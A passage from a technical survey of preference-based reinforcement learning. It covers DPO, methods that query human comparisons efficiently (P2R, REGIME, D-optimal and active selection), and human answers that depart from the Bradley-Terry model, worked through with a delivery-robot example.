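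$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one.

The depot example illustrates the cancellation. Let the reference policy pick A, B and W equally often, and let $\beta$ be 1. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best penalised policy picks them 66.5%, 24.5% and 9% of the time. Dividing each probability by the reference policy's one third and taking the logarithm gives 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31. Each value is lower than the corresponding reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.31 here, so $\log Z$ cancels when one value is subtracted from another, and the differences between the values equal the differences between the rewards.

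The loss depends only on a difference, so training can lower it while the chosen response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. The problem of undefeated options also returns. If W loses its only comparison, a flexible policy can keep reducing the loss by pushing W's probability towards zero. The penalty doesn't prevent this, because the reward gap implied by the policy grows as the policy moves away from the reference.

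Zhang and Ying point out that the derivation holds only for one-step problems or for sequences in which each action leads to a single known next state. Writing a response meets this condition, since each new piece of text is added to what is already there. A conversation doesn't, because the user can reply in many ways. The same problem arises on the canal path, where the robot takes the same action whether the bridge is open or closed, so both journeys have the same ratio of probabilities. DPO therefore predicts that the operator prefers a morning arrival to an evening arrival 50% of the time, but the actual figure is 73%. The ferry wins 44.7% of single-journey comparisons with the canal path, so DPO would make the ferry less likely even though it is better on average.

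Zhang and Ying compared the methods on a 5 × 5 grid where each move went the opposite way 40% of the time. Each episode had 20 moves. Between updates, the simulated judges compared 1,000 pairs of trajectories, with up to 1,000 judges for each pair, which is as many as a million answers. Some of the judges followed the Bradley-Terry model, and others followed a Weibull model, in which the order of presentation matters. The final policies had these average returns:

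| Method | Bradley-Terry, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 1,000 judges | Weibull, 100 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZBCPG | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model, then PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| DPO with fresh comparisons | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

With Bradley-Terry judges, ZPG's lead over the reward model is small, given margins of about 0.09. Its lead is larger with Weibull judges, partly because the test gave the correct link to ZPG but not to the reward model. Zhang and Ying attribute DPO's poor results to the random moves and a poor reference policy. The reference policy probably matters more here, since DPO with fresh comparisons used a loss with the same flaw in handling random moves and did almost as well as the reward model.

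DPO in its basic form also gives the learner no reason to try responses whose rewards are uncertain. One remedy is to favour reward functions under which a very good policy would be possible. Chen and colleagues describe a method that does this, called value-incentivized preference optimization. To remove the free constant for each prompt, it subtracts the expected reward of a fixed *calibration policy* $\pi_{\text{cal}}$. After the same substitution as in DPO, the loss gains the term

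$$\alpha\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{cal}}}\!\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\alpha$ sets its strength. This makes the calibration policy's usual responses less likely, so the learner tries others. When the learner has only old comparisons, the sign is reversed and the policy stays closer to familiar responses.

If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the method's regret grows as $\sqrt T$ multiplied by $e^{2r_{\max} + r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ bounds the size of the rewards. With $r_{\max} = 5$ and $\beta = 1$, that factor is about 3.3 million. SE-POPO avoids exponential growth in $r_{\max}$ by updating its comparator, and a later refinement of the calibration method does so by calibrating with the current policy.

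### Switching policies partway through

When the operator compares only whole journeys, the robot must still work out which decisions made one journey better than the other. To do this, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, have the robot follow its own policy for the first $h$ steps and a fixed baseline policy for the rest. The operator compares each mixed journey with one that follows the baseline throughout. The baseline can be as simple as always taking the same action, and the robot is not penalized for departing from it.

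Suppose route A is flat, so the robot can choose freely twice. Its policy is "B, then A", and the baseline always waits. If the robot switches to the baseline after one step, the journey is "B, then wait", which has a return of 1 and beats the baseline 73% of the time. If it never switches, the return is 3 and the win rate is 95%. The log-odds of winning rise from 1 to 3, so the second action added 2 to the return. Comparing only the complete journey with the baseline would give the total of 3 but not how much each action contributed.

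The learner doesn't do this subtraction directly. It fits two functions to all the answers together: a reward function $R$, and a value function $f(s,a)$, which predicts the total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. In each round, it chooses the pair that maximises

$$\lambda\big[f(s_1) - \hat V_R\big] - L_{\text{value}}(f,R) - L_{\text{pref}}(R).$$

Here $f(s_1)$ is the predicted value of the best action at the start, and $\hat V_R$ is the baseline's average return under $R$. The loss $L_{\text{pref}}$ measures how poorly $R$ fits the comparisons. The loss $L_{\text{value}}$ is high if $f$ is inconsistent with $R$, meaning that an action's predicted value differs from its reward plus the predicted value of what follows. The term in brackets encourages exploration by favouring explanations in which the robot could do much better than the baseline. Without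 $\hat V_R$, the learner could improve this term just by raising every reward.

The robot then follows the policy that looks best under $f$, makes one mixed journey for each possible switching point, and adds the new comparisons to its data. Chen and colleagues show that fitting $R$ first and choosing $f$ afterwards can fail however much data the robot collects. An error in the fitted reward can keep the robot in places where its journeys give no information that would correct the error.

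If the functions have $d$ adjustable numbers, their method needs on the order of

$$\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, d\, H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

comparisons to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on the steepness of the link. The *coverability* $C_{\text{cov}}$ is low if one distribution over states and actions can cover the places that every policy visits. With $n$ state-action pairs, it is at most $n$, because an even spread gives each pair a weight of $1/n$.

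The bound holds for random transitions and very large numbers of states. It assumes that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model with a known steepness, and that the families of functions can represent the true reward, the best policy's values and the calculations that link them. The joint fit is also hard to compute. Chen and colleagues give a simpler algorithm for numerical outcomes when transitions are deterministic. The reward of each step then equals the value before it minus the value after it, so the learner needs only $f$ and doesn't have to switch policies partway.

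Even a numerical score for a whole episode can be far less useful than a reward at each step. Chen and colleagues construct two-step tasks in which a learner that receives both rewards needs about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes, while one that receives only their noisy total needs exponentially many in $d$. This result is consistent with the bound on comparisons because coverability can be exponentially large.

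## How many comparisons does each decision cost?

The most direct way to run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on comparisons is to measure a reward whenever the algorithm needs one. After each action, the operator compares it with a fixed reference $m$ times, and the robot converts the win rate into a reward. A single comparison isn't enough, because win rates don't add up as rewards do. Two steps that each exceed the reference by one unit of reward are worth as much as one step that exceeds it by two and one that equals it, but the win rates add up to 146% for the first pair and 138% for the second.

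Measuring a lead of one unit to within half a unit took 78 comparisons. At that rate, an episode of ten decisions takes 780 comparisons, and a thousand episodes take 780,000. Wang and colleagues also point out that training has to stop after every action and wait for a person.

Most of these answers are redundant. If the robot has already measured route A at the depot, it can look up the result the next time it takes that route. It may also be able to work out the reward of a new journey from those the operator has already judged.

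### Asking only when the reward is in doubt

The Preference-to-Reward interface of Wang and colleagues, or P2R, sits between the operator and an ordinary learning algorithm. The algorithm requests the reward of an item $\tau$, which can be a whole trajectory or a single action in a state. P2R then either computes the reward or asks the operator:

1. Before training, collect all the reward functions that could be true into a set.
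2. Run a random policy once and keep the result, $\tau_0$, as the fixed reference.
3. When the algorithm requests the reward of $\tau$, check whether it has requested it before. If so, return the same number.
4. Otherwise, compute the lead of $\tau$ over $\tau_0$ under every reward function still in the set. If the highest and lowest leads are less than $2\varepsilon_0$ apart, return any of them without asking the operator.
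5. If they are further apart, ask the operator $m$ times whether $\tau$ is better than $\tau_0$. Return the number $\hat r$ for which $\sigma(\hat r)$ is closest to the share of answers in favour of $\tau$.
6. After each measurement, keep only the reward functions $r$ that fit all the measured leads closely:

$$\sum_{\text{measured } \tau} \big(r(\tau) - r(\tau_0) - \hat r(\tau)\big)^2 \le \beta.$$

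Suppose the reward is again a weighted sum of minutes and pedestrians, with true weights of −0.2 and −0.5. The reference journey takes 10 minutes and passes two pedestrians. The algorithm first requests the reward of a journey that takes 15 minutes and passes two pedestrians. The reward functions in the set give different values for this journey, so the operator answers $m$ questions, which show that its reward is about 1 unit below the reference. A second journey takes 10 minutes and passes four pedestrians, and its reward is also about 1 unit below the reference. These two measurements determine both weights. When the algorithm then requests the reward of a journey that takes 12 minutes and passes three pedestrians, all the remaining reward functions give a value about 0.9 units below the reference, so the operator doesn't have to answer any questions.

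The number of times P2R reaches step 5 depends on how flexible the reward functions are. Wang and colleagues measure this flexibility with the *eluder dimension* $d_R$, roughly the length of the longest sequence of items in which no item's reward can be determined from the rewards of the items before it. This dimension is about $d$ for a weighted sum of $d$ known features and about $SA$ for a table with $S$ states and $A$ actions.

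When the items are single actions, the reference is one action in one particular state. P2R therefore avoids the charging-point mistake, in which the robot treated waiting as equally good everywhere, but the operator has to compare actions taken in different states. The reference also comes from a random policy, so it may be poor enough to lose almost every comparison.

Fitting a complete reward model before training would also require fewer questions, but the robot would first have to find journeys that cover everything a good policy might do. Wang and colleagues note that this is at least as hard as the original learning problem. With P2R, the learning algorithm explores, and the operator judges only the journeys it finds.

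### About ten comparisons per decision

Suppose an ordinary algorithm needs $C$ episodes to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return, and still succeeds if every reward is wrong by up to $g(\varepsilon)$. Wang and colleagues prove that with P2R it needs the same number of episodes, plus a number of comparisons that grows, ignoring logarithms, as

$$\frac{d_R^2}{\alpha^2\, g(\varepsilon)^2},$$

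where $\alpha$ is the lowest slope of the link function over the possible reward differences. One factor of $d_R$ is the number of items the operator judges. The rest is the number of repetitions $m$ for each item.

$C$ doesn't appear in this formula, so an algorithm that needs ten times as many episodes takes no more of the operator's time if it tolerates the same errors. Wang and colleagues show how to make any standard algorithm tolerate errors of about $1/C$, but substituting $1/C$ for $g(\varepsilon)$ makes the number of comparisons grow as $C^2$.

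For a table of states and actions, they combine P2R with an existing algorithm called UCBVI-BF, which tolerates errors of about $\varepsilon/H$ in episodes of $H$ steps. The bounds are then

$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ episodes} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H^2S^2A^2}{\alpha^2\varepsilon^2} \text{ comparisons}.$$

Dividing the second by the first gives $SA/(H\alpha^2)$ comparisons per episode, or $SA/(H^2\alpha^2)$ per decision.

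As an example, a task might have 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, with the operator comparing single actions whose rewards differ by at most 1. The logistic function's slope α at a difference of 1 is 0.197, so $1/\alpha^2$ is about 26. Without constants and logarithms, the estimate is 40 × 26 / 10, or about 100 comparisons per episode and 10 per decision.

The permitted error $\varepsilon$ cancels out of this ratio. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples both the episodes and the comparisons, so a more precise learner still needs ten comparisons per decision. With an error of 1 on returns of up to 10, the bounds are 40,000 episodes (400,000 decisions) and 4.1 million comparisons.

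Ten comparisons per decision is a ratio of two upper bounds, and it overstates what this small task requires. There are only 40 rewards to measure, and step 3 ensures that the operator never judges the same item in two rounds of questions. The bound allows about 100,000 repeated comparisons for each reward. By the earlier formula, about 2,000 comparisons are enough to measure a reward difference of 1 to within 0.1. Measuring all 39 differences from the reference would take about 76,000 comparisons, or 0.2 per decision.

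The bound is so much higher partly because the proof covers any family of reward functions, including those in which small errors in the measured items combine into a large error elsewhere. This generality multiplies $m$ by $d_R$, which is 40 here. Another factor of 5 arises because the proof divides by the square of the slope, while the variance of a single measured difference is divided by the slope only once. Even so, the direct method would need 2,000 comparisons for each of the 400,000 decisions to reach the same precision.

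The ratio also depends on the task. With 100 states instead of 10, the formula gives 100 comparisons per decision. Once the robot has learned the rewards, it can continue making deliveries without more comparisons, so its lifetime average per decision keeps falling.

### What long trajectories do to the bound

Whole journeys are easier for the operator to judge, but their returns can differ by much more than single rewards. If each of $H$ steps earns between 0 and 1, two returns can differ by up to $H$, and the lowest slope falls roughly as $e^{-H}$:

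| Largest possible difference | Lowest slope $\alpha$ | $1/\alpha$ | $1/\alpha^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.197 | 5.1 | 26 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 9.5 | 91 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 22,600 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 22,000 | 485 million |

For ten-step journeys, the slope term is 19 million times as large as it was for single actions. This worst case occurs when a perfect journey is compared with a worthless reference, and the reference wins about one comparison in 22,000. P2R is exposed to it because its reference never changes. The SE-POPO algorithm of Chen and colleagues avoids the exponential growth by updating its comparator. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a line of work that, like SE-POPO, minimises the shortfall in win rate instead of in reward.

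Another remedy is to ask the operator to compare single actions by everything that follows from them. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) prove that the exponential term then depends on how much one wrong action can reduce the return, assuming that the robot acts perfectly afterwards. This is often much less than the full range of returns. If a wrong action at any point lowers the robot's return by at most 2 units out of 10, the second row of the table applies instead of the last. But the operator must then predict the best continuation of each action.

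### Recording journeys first and asking later

P2R still interrupts training whenever it reaches an item in doubt. Zhan and colleagues remove these interruptions with an algorithm called REGIME, which collects all the journeys before anyone answers a question. The robot first explores without any reward until it can predict where its actions lead. It then uses these predictions to choose pairs of policies. If $\phi(\pi)$ is the list of total features that policy $\pi$ collects on average, each new pair maximises

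$$\big\|\phi(\pi_0) - \phi(\pi_1)\big\|_{\Sigma^{-1}},$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ records the differences between the pairs chosen so far. This length is large when two policies differ in a way that the earlier pairs did not. If the first pairs differ mostly in minutes, the next pair will differ in pedestrians. The robot runs each pair of policies once, the operator compares all the recorded journeys, and the robot fits the reward and computes the best policy.

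With $d$ features, and ignoring the episode length and similar factors, the numbers required grow as

$$\frac{S^2Ad + d^2/\alpha^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ pairs of journeys} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{d^2/\alpha^2}{\varepsilon^2} \text{ comparisons}.$$

The number of states affects how many journeys the robot must make, but not how many pairs the operator must judge. With 1,000 states, 4 actions, 10 features and returns that differ by at most 1, the first numerator is about 40 million and the second about 2,600. The operator would judge roughly one pair of journeys for every 15,000 journeys the robot makes. Zhan and colleagues compare this with the earlier algorithm of Pacchiano and colleagues, whose bound requires an answer about every pair.

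The choice of journeys doesn't depend on any answers, so the robot can show the same recordings to a second operator with different priorities and learn her reward too. But it also means the robot can't skip a question that earlier answers have already settled. The selection rule also favours pairs with large differences, even if the operator's answer is almost certain.

### Choosing questions from a batch

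Finding the pair of policies that maximises this length is also computationally intractable in general, even when the robot knows exactly where its actions lead, as Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025) point out in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm instead explores by drawing a random reward function near the current best fit in each round, with more variation where the data are sparse. An ordinary learning algorithm finds a good policy for that reward, and the robot records one journey with this policy and one with the policy that currently looks best.

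The robot records pairs without asking about them until they would add enough information to the answers it already has. It measures information by the determinant of a matrix built from the differences in features, and in the experiments it waited until the determinant had doubled. It then selects questions by *D-optimal design*, repeatedly adding the pair that increases the determinant most until the selected questions are as informative as asking about every recorded pair once. The operator answers them as a batch, which several people can share. The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

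A few questions can replace many if they are about pairs with large differences. Suppose most of the recorded pairs differ by one minute and one pair differs by ten. This criterion counts one question about the ten-minute pair as equal to 100 questions about one-minute pairs, because it treats information as growing with the square of the difference. If the weight is −0.2 per minute, the true figure is about 42, because the answer about the ten-minute pair is more predictable and so less informative.

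Schlaginhaufen and colleagues tested the method on Cartpole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They used the simulator's reward function to answer the comparisons. An ordinary learner with access to that reward read it 4,915,200 times. The comparison learners performed similarly with at most 150 comparisons, and the version with D-optimal design used the fewest.

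These two numbers aren't directly comparable, because a reward reading covers one step, while a comparison covers two trajectories of 150 steps each. A person would have had to watch 300 trajectories. The comparison learners also practised for longer, with 900 policy updates. If each update used as many simulated steps as the ordinary learner's updates did, they took about 88 million decisions, or nearly 600,000 for each comparison, which is far from ten comparisons per decision. Simulated practice is easy to generate, and the algorithm assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so it only has to learn the weights.

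The theoretical guarantees are weaker. Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove that a basic version, which asks about every pair, needs on the order of $d^3/(\alpha\varepsilon^2)$ comparisons, compared with the $d^3/(\alpha^2\varepsilon^2)$ they give for P2R. For returns that differ by up to 10, this reduces the slope term from 485 million ($1/\alpha^2$) to 22,000 ($1/\alpha$). They have no such improvement for the version that selects which questions to ask. They cite a proof that, in the worst case, a learner whose total loss over $T$ rounds grows only as $\sqrt{T}$ must ask a number of questions proportional to $T$.

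### Spending answers on close pairs

D-optimal design tries to measure the whole reward function well. If the robot only needs to know which option in each pair is better, it can stop asking about a pair as soon as the sign of the difference is clear. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, build two algorithms on this idea. The simpler one keeps an estimate of the reward difference for each pair, with a margin of error, and always asks about the pair with the largest value of

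$$\text{margin of error} - |\text{estimated difference}|.$$

A pair with an estimated difference of 3 and a margin of 2 scores −1, so its sign is already clear. A pair with an estimated difference of 0.1 and a margin of 0.5 scores 0.4. The robot asks about the second pair, even though that pair's estimate is more precise.

Zhao and Jun analyse a case with $d$ pairs that provide no information about one another. One difference is a small number $\varepsilon$ and the rest are 1. A method that always asks about the least precisely measured pair spreads its questions almost evenly, so it needs about $d/\varepsilon^2$ answers. Their method needs about $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. In the earlier counts, finding the better option took 1,080 comparisons for a difference of 0.1 and 11 for a difference of 1. At those rates, 100 pairs would need 108,000 answers if each were asked about equally often, but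 only about 2,200 if the questions stopped early on the easy pairs.

Their second algorithm calculates how to divide the questions among the pairs, and its guarantee depends on the actual differences instead of the worst case. Once it has determined every sign, it asks the annotators every question from its main phase again and fits the final reward to the new answers alone. It needs new answers because the proof only holds if the choice of questions doesn't depend on the answers used in the final fit.

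Zhao and Jun also prove a lower bound for any method. The leading term of their own bound is close to this lower bound when the differences are moderate, but the possible gap grows exponentially with the largest difference. With differences of up to 5, the leading term could be 19 times too high.

In a test on human preferences between chatbot replies, the simpler algorithm chose 50 questions at a time. Averaged over 50 runs, its reward models predicted preferences in unseen data more accurately than those trained on questions chosen by five other methods. D-optimal design started well and then improved little. Asking only about the pairs that looked closest started slowly and caught up. When the reward models had to pick the best of eight new replies, the algorithm's advantage over D-optimal design was smaller, and some differences between methods were within the margin of error.

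### Ranking several options at once

An operator who looks at several journeys together can rank them all. In the Plackett-Luce model, the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, the operator chooses the first journey with probability proportional to its strength, then chooses the second from the rest in the same way, and so on. Under this model, comparisons within a ranking are independent if they have no journey in common. In a ranking of A, B, C and D, for example, the order of A and B gives no information about the order of C and D.

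Wang and colleagues use this property to shorten step 5 of P2R. The robot puts $K/2$ copies of the new journey and $K/2$ copies of the reference into one ranking, then pairs each new copy with a reference copy to get $K/2$ independent answers. This lowers the bound on the number of questions by a factor of $K$, or by a factor of $m$ if $K$ is larger than $m$.

They doubt that this would work with people, and suggest that the saving may be an artefact of the model. An operator who received five copies of each journey would presumably recognise them and put all the copies of the better one on top, so her ranking would contain only one answer instead of five. The ordinary version of step 5 has a similar weakness if one operator answers the same question $m$ times.

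Ranking different journeys is a more realistic way to ask fewer questions. A ranking of four journeys covers six pairs, but the answers for those pairs aren't independent. If A is above B and B is above C, then A must be above C, so the journeys have only 24 possible orders, while six separate comparisons have 64 possible results. A robot that treats the ranking as six independent answers will be too confident in its estimates. It can avoid this by using the Plackett-Luce probability of the whole ranking to fit the rewards.

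### Comparisons for language models

For a language model, each response to a prompt counts as one decision, and most methods use one comparison per prompt. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) tested how much choosing better comparisons can reduce the number needed. The team trained Gemma, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on up to 200,000 prompts. A larger reward model, fitted to real human feedback, supplied the preferences according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

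The standard method first collected all its comparisons, using responses from the starting model, then fitted a reward model and trained the policy. The new method updated both models after every 64 comparisons and also chose which responses to compare. For each prompt, it generated 16 responses and scored them with 100 slightly different versions of the reward model. It then collected a comparison for the pair whose predicted win rate varied most across the versions. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, this rule selected the answers "positive" and "Neutral", while the least informative pair was "Positive" and "Positive sentiment".

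The new method matched the standard one using fewer than 20,000 comparisons instead of 200,000. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active selection achieved two- to fivefold gains. The tenfold gain comes partly from frequent updates, since a version that updated as often but compared random pairs also did much better than the standard method. Asghari and colleagues predict that a million comparisons with the new method would match a billion with the standard one, but they got that figure by extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. From their description, the learner appears to have generated 32 responses for each comparison, which is about 0.03 comparisons per decision, counting each response as a decision.

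Active selection can also help when there are few comparisons. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) trained reward models based on a very small language model, Pythia-70M, using another model in place of the human annotator. With 1,400 comparisons, the share of correctly predicted preferences averaged 59.7% over three runs with active selection, against 56.1% with random selection. With 3,500 comparisons, the best active setting reached 63.5%, against 54.9% with random selection. Chance may explain part of this larger difference, because it comes from a single run in which random selection did worse than it had with 1,400 comparisons.

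The prompts in that experiment came from a public dataset of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies, which has about 112,000 comparisons for training and 12,500 for testing. To put such numbers in terms of human work, suppose that every answer takes one minute:

| Comparisons | Where the number comes from | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | Cartpole, upper limit | 2.5 |
| 3,500 | Larger test by Cercola and colleagues | 58 |
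| 20,000 | Gemma, new method | 333 |
| 112,000 | Helpful and harmless dataset, training part | 1,870 |
| 200,000 | Gemma, standard method | 3,330 |
| 4.1 million | P2R bound for 40 rewards | 69,000 |

One minute per comparison is only an assumption, and the total time depends heavily on it. Comparing two short replies may take a few seconds, while checking two long programs could take an hour. At an hour each, 20,000 comparisons would take one person about ten years of full-time work.

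## What happens when people do not answer as the model says?

The counts in the last section assume that answers follow the Bradley-Terry formula. If the answers don't follow it, fitting still gives every option a score, and more answers make those scores more precise but don't correct them. What the scores measure then depends on how people answered.

### Judging a journey by more than its rewards

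A learner that compares clips of journeys usually assumes that the operator judges each clip by the sum of its rewards. Suppose a delivery robot gets a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches the customer's door. One clip shows it taking two steps towards the door, and another shows it taking two steps away. Both clips sum to −2, so the model predicts that the operator will choose between them at random, even though only the first brings the robot closer to the door. The model also scores a clip of a car speeding at a wall more highly if the clip ends just before the crash, because the sum then leaves out the penalty for crashing.

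Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a clip by its *regret*, meaning how much its decisions reduced the best return still possible. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best return from state $s$. If nothing is random, a clip from $s_0$ to $s_n$ has the regret

$$V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

The rest of the Bradley-Terry formula stays the same, except that the clip with lower regret is now preferred more often. Two steps towards the door have a regret of 0. Two steps away have a regret of 4, because the robot wastes two steps and needs two more to get back. The model now predicts that the operator will prefer the first clip 98% of the time. When outcomes are random, regret compares each action's expected return with that of the best action, so buying a lottery ticket is a bad decision even if the ticket wins.

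Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers of this kind identify the set of optimal policies, even if the answers contain no errors. A clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal, so the clips the operator ranks highest reveal the optimal actions in every state. Any reward function that reproduces her answers must agree on those actions. The proof also covers tasks of varying length and an unknown discount factor, two cases in which answers based on summed rewards can fail to identify the optimal policies. Answering by regret also avoids the problem of the canal path, because the operator prefers the path that is better on average, even in a clip where the bridge was closed. But she has to know which path that is, so she must do the robot's planning herself before she can answer.

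To test the regret and summed-reward models on people, Knox and colleagues taught online workers a delivery game on a 10 × 10 grid, with rewards stated in dollars. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost $1 or $2. The researchers kept 1,812 preferences from 50 people who had understood the rules. On held-out answers, the average loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. This means they gave the observed answers typical probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%, so the regret model did better but still left much unexplained.

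The choice of model mattered less for the final policies when there was enough data. With about 180 answers or more, the regret model and the summed-reward model always led to near-optimal returns, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With fewer answers, the regret model reached near-optimal returns more often. Some of the answers came from a second round of questions designed to help the summed-reward model, which had done worse than a random policy without those answers.

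If the operator judges by regret but the robot fits summed rewards, the robot learns a score for each step equal to the step's negative regret plus a constant. The best action in each state therefore scores highest. In a task without randomness, this is potential shaping with $V^*$ as the potential, so it preserves the best policy unless the constant makes longer journeys look better. But the scores depend on the current map, so they may mislead the robot if a new street opens.

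### Judging by an imagined future

An operator can also be wrong about what will happen after a clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} r_t + V(s_n),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of the future return, right or wrong. Unlike regret, this score doesn't subtract the value of the starting state. Suppose one clip shows the robot ten steps from the door and moving closer, and another shows it three steps away and moving back. The regret model predicts that the operator will prefer the first clip 88% of the time, because it shows the better decision. If her estimates are correct, the bootstrapped model predicts that she will prefer the second 99% of the time, because it ends nearer the door.

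Marklund and Van Roy give an example in which a person wants a robot to reach a treasure on a grid. The person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, so they prefer a clip in which it moves left. A learner that uses regret and assumes the person knows the map has to fit this choice with a large reward on the left. With bootstrapped return, the learner can instead fit the choice with a high value of $V$ there and keep the reward function correct.

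The Alignment Theorem gives conditions under which this separation works. It assumes that a reward function describes what the person wants from whole futures, and that the person judges a clip by the future they imagine after it. The imagined future can be wrong, but its long-run averages must not depend on where it starts. Under these assumptions, if a reward function and a value function together reproduce the person's preferences between clips, the reward function ranks whole futures as the person does. The method also recovers a suitable reward if people only add up the rewards they see. It requires fitting a value function as well as a reward function.

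### People who disagree

Suppose a delivery company asks its customers to compare three places to leave a parcel. The 45% of customers in the second row live where thieves take parcels from doorsteps. The numbers show how much each group values each place:

| Customers | Doorstep | Locker | Neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 45% | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Average | 5.5 | 9.45 | 6.65 |

Every customer always answers according to their own values. If the company asks only about the doorstep and the locker, the doorstep wins 55% of comparisons and gets the higher score, although the locker is worth far more on average. If it asks about all three pairs equally often, the fitted scores are 0.53 for the locker, 0 for the doorstep and −0.99 for the neighbour. The order of the first two has reversed, and the predictions are poor:

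| Comparison | Actual | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Doorstep beats locker | 55% | 37% |
| Doorstep beats neighbour | 55% | 73% |
| Locker beats neighbour | 100% | 82% |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, explain this order. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that affects the answers but is missing from the learner's data, such as who is answering, on what day or under which instructions. They prove that if the learner compares every pair equally often and each option has its own score, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda count, the average rate at which each option beats the others. This is because the best fit makes each option's predicted total of wins equal its actual total, and a higher score always means more predicted wins. Here the averages are 72.5% for the locker, 55% for the doorstep and 22.5% for the neighbour.

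The locker comes first because it always beats the neighbour. The theft makes no difference to its score. If the second group ranked the places in the same order but hardly cared where their parcels went, the answers and scores would be identical. The result also depends on which options the company includes. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, note that this is a particular problem for language models, which can generate many near-copies of one answer. Adding copies changes the scores even if nobody's preferences change. The paper describes a remedy that gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others.

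Customers can also exploit the rule. If the 55% group falsely said that the neighbour was better than the locker, the locker's average would fall to 45% and the doorstep would come first. Some developers replace each panel's answers with its majority vote before fitting, which would also put the doorstep first, because a majority prefers it to both the locker and the neighbour. Halpern and colleagues report that a reward model that has to compute scores from a limited set of features can even rank a response below one that every annotator considers worse.

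If each person's answers are noisy, strong preferences count for a little more than weak ones, but only up to a limit. Suppose 70% of people prefer option A by one unit of reward and 30% prefer option B by four. B has the higher average reward, but A wins 52% of the pooled comparisons, because making a preference four times as strong raises a person's chance of choosing their favourite only from 73% to 98%. Unless the link function is linear, pooled win rates can't reliably show which option has the higher average reward.

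One remedy is to collect more than one answer from each person. If the pooled answers are evenly split between two options, everyone may be indifferent, or two equal groups may strongly disagree. Asking each person again would help distinguish these cases, because indifferent people would change their answer about half the time, while people with strong preferences would repeat theirs. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under some conditions on the structure of preferences, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the mix of preferences in the population. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* instead infers a hidden variable for each user and makes the reward model and the policy depend on it.

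Siththaranjan and colleagues keep one model for everybody but estimate a range of possible scores for each option. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others had judged whether a response avoided helping with harmful requests. The ranges were wide where these aims conflicted. Penalising wide ranges made the reward model much less likely to prefer responses that complied with jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The method shows where raters disagree, but the developer still has to decide whose preference should prevail.

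### Cycles

A careful operator can have preferences that fit no scale. Suppose she compares routes on speed, battery use and pedestrians, and picks the one that is better on two of the three:

| Route | Rank for speed | Rank for battery use | Rank for pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Pooling people's answers can also create such a cycle, even when each person's own ranking is consistent.

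If each route wins two-thirds of its comparisons with the next one in the cycle, all three have an average win rate of 50%. The fitted model therefore gives them equal scores and predicts 50% for every pair. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that, in general, training finds the Bradley-Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the true ones. Closeness is measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence, with each pair weighted by how often it occurs in the data.

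The choice of questions can then determine the ranking. If the operator compares A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the fitted order is A, C, B, with A 0.59 units ahead of B. If she compares B with C most often, the order is B, A, C. Her preferences are the same in both cases, and collecting more answers in the same proportions wouldn't change either result.

Pukdee and colleagues also describe data that always fit the model, even if nobody compared the responses. A developer draws every winning response from one source and every losing response from another, independently for each prompt. A response's score is then the natural logarithm of the ratio between how often the first source produces it and how often the second does. A response that is twice as common among the winners as among the losers scores 0.69.

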